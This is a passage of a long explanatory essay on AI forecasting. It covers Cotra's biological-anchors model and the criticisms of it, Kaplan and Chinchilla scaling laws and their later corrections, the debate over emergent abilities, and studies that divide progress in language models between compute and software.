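Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, focused on training in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain and how many examples it would need to learn from, and from these she calculated the compute for a training run. The number of examples was very uncertain, so she used several versions, depending on whether the system had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years. An extreme version counted all the computation in animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution. She weighted the versions and then projected when a developer could afford that much compute, given trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms.

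Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022).

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) revisits Cotra's inputs, relying on John Crox's comparison of them with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. Her large mistake was in algorithmic progress, which in these forecasts means all software progress. She expected it to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a threefold gain. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She based it mostly on one study of image-recognition systems, then adjusted it towards slower progress.

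Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's figures. Software accounts for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. By the same figures, compute without any software gains also grew 3.6-fold a year, so her growth rate was about what she would have got by predicting compute perfectly and leaving out software progress.

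Alexander puts the gap in her model at about twelve factors of ten. Closing it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year from compute alone, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, which includes software progress. If these numbers are roughly right, software progress nearly halves the wait. Compute still contributes slightly more than half of the yearly growth, but it cannot determine the date by itself.

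### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought the whole method was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power it takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, so they could not date its arrival even with a perfect forecast of hardware.

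Yudkowsky compared the method to predicting AI from electricity use. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI arrives once a computer can draw 20 watts. Machines use energy differently from brains, and he thought they use computation differently too. He also applied Cotra's assumption about software to the past. It seemed to imply that the techniques of 2006 could match any AI system of 2021 if given about fifty times as much compute, which he found hard to believe.

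In the same essay, an imaginary Moravec reasonably replies that computing power grew so fast that even a thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain would move the date by only about ten years. His argument holds only if the available method can reach the goal at all.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had estimated when one very expensive method would become affordable, and had not tried to predict which method would succeed. If somebody found a cheaper method first, AI would arrive sooner, so her date was better understood as a soft upper limit. Cotra had also written that her model probably overstated the chance of AI in the short run, because the need for data or testing might delay it even when the compute was affordable.

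Karnofsky's reply saves the forecast by giving up the claim that compute alone determines the date. A soft limit also holds only if the compute-heavy route works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. GPT-3's successors have since become much more capable, but developers changed more than their size, so his guess was never properly tested.

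The two sides still disagree about how to judge the result. Alexander sees no change of paradigm since 2020 and thinks Cotra was right to expect smooth, measurable progress. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, counters that models that spend more compute on each answer are the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It argues that GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before.

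Yudkowsky was right that forecasters could not predict the date from hardware alone, and Cotra's largest error was in the part of her model that represented growing knowledge. But Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about measuring that knowledge. Researchers have since roughly estimated its yearly effect, and including that estimate changes the forecast greatly.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Moravec's date of about 2030 for a brain-equivalent home computer and Bostrom's forecast of the first third of the century have not yet passed. Cotra's model allowed some chance of an early arrival, but in February 2026 Alexander judged that a date around the 2050s was no longer plausible. He wrote that most of the discussion had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. However, he was comparing Cotra's forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong.

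Forecasters have mostly kept compute as the basis of their forecasts and dropped the comparisons with biology. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which added AI systems speeding up AI research, produced a forecast of 2043. Crox got 2030 from the same model using Epoch AI's growth rates. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures, praised Cotra's framework but replaced her anchors with his own estimates of the compute required.

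Forecasters also use the length of tasks that AI models can complete, a measure that does not start from compute. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. AI Futures guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. This approach avoids having to guess how much compute human-level AI needs. However, compute, algorithms and data all lengthen the tasks a model can do, so the trend alone can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

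## How added compute improves a model, and why abilities can appear suddenly

Language models get better at predicting text when developers use more compute to train them. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to measurements of this improvement. Scaling laws are some of the best evidence for the compute account, because they show the effect of scale while the method stays the same. But they only describe a model's error in predicting text, and the danger depends on what the model can do.

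### What the loss measures

The loss, a model's average error in predicting text, depends on the probability the model gave to each token that actually followed:

loss on one token = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 100%, the loss is 0. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have an average loss of about 10.8. An average loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%. No model can reach an average loss of zero on ordinary text, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

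### What Kaplan and colleagues found

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in scale multiplied it by the same factor. For compute, the relation was

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

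Each tenfold increase in compute, used efficiently, therefore reduced the loss by about 11% from its previous level. The trends spanned more than six factors of ten without levelling off, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must level off before the loss reaches zero.

The shape of the network mattered surprisingly little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This supports the compute account, at least for transformers, since scale affected the loss far more than design details did. But the loss fell smoothly only when model size and data grew together. If one stayed fixed, increasing the other reduced the loss by less and less.

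Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending most of a growing compute budget on larger models, with parameters growing as compute^0.73 and training tokens only as compute^0.27. Developers largely followed this advice. Gopher, a 2021 model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, but was trained on about the same number of tokens.

### The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues

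In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested the advice by training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so within each budget, larger models were trained on fewer tokens. An intermediate size gave the lowest loss, and both that size and the matching number of tokens grew roughly with the square root of compute.

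They also fitted a formula to all their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The constants *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

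The formula's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. Refitting the formula to these runs gave noticeably different values.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
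|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Hoffmann's team confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program stopping before it found the best values. The early stop also explained why their reported margins of error were so small that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit even worse. Correcting the constants lowered the formula's recommendation from about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two methods, to about 20, which agrees with both.

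The corrected formula implies that Gopher was too large and trained on too few tokens for its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size but learned from more than four times as many tokens. The last row of this table extends the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, with *E* |
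|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla with 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. According to the formula, 1% more tokens would have reduced its loss almost three times as much as 1% more parameters, whereas for Chinchilla the two effects were nearly equal. The models differed only slightly in total loss, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Growth in compute can't explain that gap, which arose mainly because researchers had learned to use compute better.

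### Why the earlier advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan and colleagues had distorted their comparison by using the same learning rate schedule for all their models, however long the training. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually during training.

That explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original result and then corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. They began with an exponent of 0.84 for model size on their main dataset. Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate slowly rises, lowered it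 to 0.60. The original warm-up was so long that small models had to train for longer than was ideal to get past it, which made them seem to need more data than they did. Adjusting the later decline of the learning rate, as Hoffmann's team had suggested, only lowered the exponent to 0.57. When Porian and colleagues instead tuned the other training settings for each model size, they got 0.50 with no decline in the learning rate.

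Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the error to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues had also left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers the network can process. These are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a very small one. When Pearce and Song simulated small models with Hoffmann's formula and left out the same parameters, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

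The two studies differ on how much each mistake contributed, but in both the error came from small models. The mistakes hardly matter in a large model, but they changed the slope of the trend line that developers extended to large ones. Some accounts still give a version of the older explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to measurements taken early in training, before the models had finished learning. Porian and colleagues' final experiments count against this, because they got the right answer from a single run per model size, measured at many points during training.

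The correction made data much more important. A developer with 100 times as much compute would have needed about 3.5 times as many tokens under the old advice, but ten times as many under the new. Developers began to train smaller models on more text, and many now go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run once trained.

### What scaling laws assume

Hoffmann's formula has no term for the method used to build a model. Its constants apply to one kind of transformer, trained in one way on one kind of text, and a better method changes them. An improvement that lowers *A* has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by a fixed factor, whatever its scale. Raising the exponent α is a scale-dependent improvement, because the equivalent factor grows with the size of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for ways to raise both exponents.

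This limits how useful the formula is for judging the common account's third premise, that older methods would have become dangerous with more compute. A law fitted to transformers doesn't predict how a 2012 image-recognition system would have improved with more compute, or whether it would ever have learned to write.

The formula also assumes a supply of fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on less than one full pass through the data, so every additional token was new material. If fresh text runs out, the data term stops falling, however large the model becomes.

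Even within these limits, the fitted curves are uncertain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions, and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. Researchers are also still revising the formula's shape. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that matches several sets of training runs more closely than Hoffmann's. The general pattern, a smooth decline with diminishing returns, is much more certain than any particular set of constants.

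### How a smooth improvement can produce a jump

By the formula, giving Chinchilla 100 times as much compute would lower its loss by only about 4%. The typical probability of the right token would rise from 13.9% to 15.2%. Such a small change could still give a model a new ability, because many tasks require a long series of correct steps, and small improvements at each step multiply.

If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A rise of nine percentage points in accuracy per step therefore takes the model from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

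How sudden this looks depends on how quickly the errors decline. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of a mistake:

| Compute | Success per step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 95% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 98.75% | 53% |

Tests of only the finished task would show almost no success in the first two rows, then rapid progress. But the error rate on individual steps halves with each row, so someone who measured it could predict the later rows quite well. With compute growing fivefold a year, the rows would be about 1.4 years apart, so even this "jump" would take several years.

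The example assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them. A model that checks its work could succeed much earlier. Forecasters now track the length of task a model can complete, which tends to grow more steadily than its score on any one task. The arithmetic may also help explain why. At 90% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99%, with a tenth of the error rate, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, roughly ten times as long.

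### The claim of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argues that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the results of small models.

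| Task | Model | Compute at which the ability appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on the MMLU exam | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last case supports the compute explanation. GPT-3 could not do this task from a single example, and its developers suspected that the design was at fault. They suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a later Google model, succeeded without that change, while a smaller version of PaLM trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 did far worse. This suggests that GPT-3 failed at least partly because it lacked scale.

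Other cases show that the threshold depends on how a model is built and trained. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do simple arithmetic. At first, training models to follow written instructions seemed to help only at about 10²³ FLOP and to make small models worse, but another team soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues themselves cautioned that the threshold for an ability is not fixed and that better data could lower it.

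### Are the jumps real?

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument, which works like the 50-step example. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and gives no credit unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score about 59%. With partial credit, the improvement would look gradual. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures of that kind, most of the curves became smooth, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

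Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their tasks, the loss fell steadily in small models even while scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that sudden improvements also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

The scoring argument matters more for predicting abilities than for judging how dangerous they are. If an attack on a computer network needs 50 correct steps, an attacker usually gains little from completing 45 of them. In that case, the all-or-nothing score tracks the harm, even if a score that gives partial credit provides earlier warning.

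In a later study, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that the jumps also depend on how much a model has trained on questions similar to those in the test. Without extra training of this kind, older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After training on 64,000 similar examples, but not on the test itself, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 23 times less. The extra training took very little compute, and scores then rose much more steadily with compute.

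The jump in MMLU scores remained when the researchers used a measure that accounts for the probability a model gives to each answer. It shrank when they changed the format so that the model no longer had to pick a letter from a list. Small models apparently knew some of the answers but could not handle multiple-choice questions, so part of the jump came from learning to handle the format rather than from gaining knowledge.

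The newest work suggests that some jumps are real and that their timing depends partly on luck. Training starts from random parameter values, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares models that start from different ones. It cites Zhao and colleagues (2026), who found that on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely, depending on their starting values. Larger models succeed more often. The study also followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found that an ability appeared sharply when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task.

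These models had at most 410 million parameters, so the effect may be weaker in frontier models. If it also occurs in frontier models, a given amount of compute would determine only the probability that a model has an ability. A developer who trains one very large model would not know whether a second run with the same compute would have differed in whether the model gained the ability.

### Predicting when a dangerous ability will appear

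Safety researchers worried early on about sudden jumps in ability. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that dangerous abilities might appear without warning as models grew. Evidence since then has made such jumps less mysterious but has not removed the risk.

A developer with a good scaling law can estimate a planned model's loss before training it. To predict a dangerous ability, the developer would also have to know how low the loss must be for that ability to appear. Wei and colleagues found that they could not identify this threshold by tracking the loss for their tasks, which were harmless ones such as unscrambling words. Post-training further weakens the link between loss and ability, because it can add abilities without changing the pre-training loss.

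Forecasters do better once models have begun to succeed at a task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They assumed that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat while the test is too hard, then steep, then flat again near full marks. On the first flat part, it is hard to tell from the scores how far away success is. Ho and colleagues thought this probably led their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest and hardest tests. A forecast based on those estimates would tend to put success too late, which is more dangerous than putting it too early.

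Combining easy and hard tests gives a steadier trend. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and predicted that AI would then have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. At the rate of progress they measured, that range spans more than a year of progress. Their forecast, like others based on task length, doesn't identify how much compute the ability requires.

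A developer could get earlier warning by testing the separate steps of a dangerous task, or by training small models on similar tasks and measuring how their scores grow with compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the second approach could be useful for safety. It would still require tasks similar enough to the dangerous one, and its estimate would apply only to the methods and data the developer had tried.

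Nobody can therefore reliably predict how much compute a dangerous ability will take, and most abilities probably have no single threshold. This uncertainty is large enough to change estimates of when an ability will appear. For example, practice questions lowered the compute threshold for MMLU by a factor of 23, equivalent to about two years of compute growth at fivefold a year.

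## How much of the progress studies attribute to compute

Scaling laws hold the method fixed, but methods and data changed along with compute, so several research groups have tried to estimate how much each contributed to the improvement. For language models, most of them attribute the largest share to compute. The meaning of that share depends on how they calculate it.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose engineers run an old method with far more compute, and its test score rises by 10 points. A new method without the extra compute adds 2 points, but the two changes together add 30. Compute is then credited with 10 of the 30 points if it is counted first, but 28 if it is counted after the new method.

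| Order of the changes | Points from compute | Points from the method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 10 | 20 |
| Method first | 28 | 2 |
| Average | 19 | 11 |

The average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. Compute by itself adds 10 of the 30 points, and another 18 appear only when both changes are present. The Shapley value splits those 18 evenly, which brings compute's share to 19 points, or 63%.

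Compute would get the same 63% if it added 19 points alone, the method added 11 alone, and combining them added nothing more. It would also get 63% if it added 8 points alone and the method added none alone. The share therefore can't be used to work out how far the old method would have gone with more compute. If a system became dangerous at 25 points, compute would get most of the credit for the danger, even though the extra compute would not have produced a dangerous system without the new method.

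### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used the Shapley value to study image recognition. They started with a dataset of 124 models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, number of training images and year of publication. The year stands in for better algorithms because it captures the improvement that compute and data don't explain.

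One study of image-recognition models compared pairs of well-known models and attributed 25% to 70% of the improvement to algorithms, about 30% to 55% to compute, and the rest to larger sets of training images. Between AlexNet and the most accurate model in the comparison, algorithms accounted for 42% of the improvement and compute for 44%. Algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute in the later ones.

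The formula also implies that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. But this rate depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. The halving time was 7.7 months for models that classify 60% of the pictures correctly, and less than one month for 88%, which was near the limit of what models could then do. An old method can reach a lower accuracy with more compute, but it may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a higher one. Better algorithms therefore explain nearly all of the progress at high accuracies.

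This is a problem for the compute explanation, because an ability that only the newest models have is hard to achieve. The figure for 88% accuracy is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so its exact value is unreliable, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

### Language models up to 2023

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to text. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, amount of training data and loss on standard collections of text. They then multiplied the numbers of parameters and tokens in Hoffmann's formula by factors that grow every year, so that a model from 2022 behaves like a larger model from 2015 trained on more text. After trying about 90 variants, they chose one that was good at predicting the results of models left out of the fit.

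Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. They call this algorithmic progress, but it is software progress in the wider sense, because their data can't separate better algorithms from better training text. In the first version of the paper, they gave an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time. They widened it to between 2 and 22 months in the NeurIPS version, so the compute needed could have fallen by anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

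If the central estimate held from 2014 to 2023, software progress over those years was equivalent to having about 22,000 times as much compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

The Shapley analysis attributed a larger share to compute, 60% to 95%. One reason is that this figure includes the growth in training data, which Erdil and Besiroglu counted separately. Compute and data together also reach 58% in their comparison of AlexNet with the best later model. Another reason is that the share rose over time. Scaling accounted for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to a better one from 2016, and for 93% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

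Ho and colleagues warned that their data do not directly show a 22,000-fold saving. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with an enormous amount of compute, so they had to guess from their fitted curve how such a model would have performed. Developers also tended to introduce better methods and more compute at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the transformer alone had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. That is about a fifth of all the software progress in the period. But the paper adds that the transformer may also have made it possible to use far more compute productively, in which case some of the gains credited to scaling depended on it. Likewise, in the example with 30 points, the new method adds only 2 points by itself but raises the value of the extra compute from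 10 points to 28.

### Whitfill's criticism

The formula for language models assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that methods differ between developers, and that developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

A developer with excellent methods might take the lead with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival needs far more to keep up. Comparing their models would suggest that data makes little difference, so the formula would underrate data and attribute too much of the progress to the passing years, which stand in for software. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula would overrate data and attribute too little of the progress to software.

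Whitfill found one piece of evidence that Ho and colleagues credited too much of the progress to software. They estimated the data exponent β in Hoffmann's formula at about 0.04, but in controlled experiments it is about 0.37. Their method divides by this exponent to get the rate of software progress, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

The factor of nine applies to the growth rate. A threefold saving every year would shrink to about 13% a year, and the 22,000-fold gain since 2014 would shrink to about threefold. Compute's share of the growth in effective compute would rise from 58% to 93%.

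Such a correction would greatly strengthen the compute account, but Whitfill called it a first-pass argument. The exponents could differ for other reasons, and the original paper attributed the difference to the size of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on whether developers with better methods used more data or less.

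In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year, because studies using different methods agree on that. One of the studies he lists, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, also has a central estimate of threefold a year, with a range from 2 to 40. The criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt the precision of the 2024 estimate, but it only weakly supports replacing it with one nine times slower.

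### A study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores, adjusted for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

The regression predicts a model's score from its training compute, the period in which it came out and the company that made it. The effect of the period measures progress that all developers share, and the effect of the company measures that company's own methods, the "secret sauce" of the title. Any variation in scores that these three factors don't explain is specific to the model.

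The formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between right and wrong answers, because scores can't rise above 100%. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 30% to about 49%, or 80% to about 90%. Shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, added 0.69, the same as using 7.5 times as much compute.

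Compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in score among all 809 models. After allowing for compute, period and company, 47% of the variation remained unexplained. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers, and models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of about 40.

Among the best models alone, compute accounts for most of the performance. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, had the highest score in the first period, at 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the highest in the last period, at 84.6%, and used about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues calculated that compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Those percentages describe the level each model reached. The gain from one model to the other is easier to interpret, and the table below compares it with changes in the smallest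 model from a major developer that scored at least 15%.

| Source of change (in log-odds) | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, with rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

For the best models, compute accounts for more than the entire gain, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the formula predicts for its compute. In the other column, compute fell 50-fold while the score hardly changed. When small developers are included, the compute needed to score 15% fell about 8,000-fold.

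### The frontier and a fixed score

Shared progress contributes 0.7 to both columns. They differ only in the use of compute, but that difference is enough to suggest opposite conclusions about what drives progress.

Developers at the frontier increase both training compute and the gain from better software, and whichever grows faster gets the larger share of the credit for progress. Reaching a fixed score always takes about the same effective compute, which combines the two, so the training compute needed falls as software improves. Progress towards a fixed score then looks as if it came from software alone, because the comparison leaves out the growth in compute.

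Compute's share of progress at the frontier therefore depends partly on how much companies spent. If compute grows fivefold a year and better software cuts the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute. If companies only doubled their compute each year, its share would be 39%, with the same software progress and scaling laws.

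Comparing frontier models is the right way to date the first dangerous system, while comparing models at a fixed score matters more for estimating how many others can soon build one. But this study's frontier figures are based on only two of its 809 models, so they are much less reliable than a sample of that size would normally provide.

### Problems with the 5,000-fold increase

Llama 2 70B had the best score in the data for its period, but GPT-4, a better model, had already come out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 26 times as much compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. This is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list.

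Epoch AI's figures give a much smaller increase, about 17-fold in the largest known training run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025. If better software cut the compute needed for the same performance threefold a year over those two years, added compute supplied 56% of the growth in effective compute. If the cut was sixfold a year, added compute supplied 44%.

Because the outside estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that scored 73.2%, and compute again made the largest contribution. However, they calculated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, and DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Their figure of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP appears to count all of them. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is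 four times the compute of Llama 2 70B rather than 80 times.

Under the study's formula, a fourfold increase in compute adds about 0.5 to the log-odds, while the gain between the two scores was about 1.8, so compute would explain roughly a quarter of the gain. This correction is rough, because recounting every model of this kind would also change the formula. But it means the second analysis gives little support to the first.

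The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering, because the data didn't include that compute. When Mertens and colleagues put them back, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The sample ends in March 2025, and the pattern may have changed since. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, training compute explains little of that year's progress.

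### The estimate from combined test scores

The Rosetta Stone paper of December 2025, which combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability, also estimates software progress in a way that partly avoids the problem Whitfill had raised. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Llama models. Meta trained the models within each family with the same methods and the same kind of data, so the differences between them show the effect of compute alone.

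A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units of ability, averaged over the three families. (GPT-5 is about 0.55 units above GPT-4.5.) The researchers then subtracted the effect of compute from the progress of the best models. This left a rise of 0.30 units a year, the improvement expected if compute had stayed constant. Compute would have to grow about sixfold every year to produce the same rise, so they estimate software progress at about sixfold a year.

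The result depends strongly on which model family is used. The Llama 2 models imply that software reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a factor of about 20. Compute made less difference among the Llama 3.1 models, so software has to explain more of the progress in other models. With statistical uncertainty included, the yearly factor ranges from 1 (no reduction) to 50.

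The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. If software contributed 0.30 units, compute contributed the other 0.25, or about 46%. Compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to contribute that much, which is close to the growth Epoch AI measures directly, and this agreement gives the estimate some support. But software's contribution could be from about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so compute's share of the progress could be from about four fifths down to a tenth.

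| Study | Period | Fall in compute for the same result | Share credited to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | images, from 2012 | about 2.5-fold a year | 30% to 55%, without data |
| Ho and colleagues | text, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold a year | 60% to 95%, with data |
| Mertens and colleagues | text, 2022 to 2025 | 7.5-fold in under two years, from shared progress | more than the whole gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 |
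| Ho and colleagues | 38 tests, up to 2025 | about 6-fold a year | about 46%, by the arithmetic above |

In Epoch AI's essay, Ho's best guess is that software progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, which is higher than any of these estimates. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times a year. At tenfold, software would contribute more than compute growing fivefold a year.

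Compute was therefore plausibly the largest contributor to progress in language models up to 2023. The evidence for later years is more evenly balanced, and the only study that attributes an overwhelming share of progress to compute depends on two doubtful endpoints.

### From shares to dates

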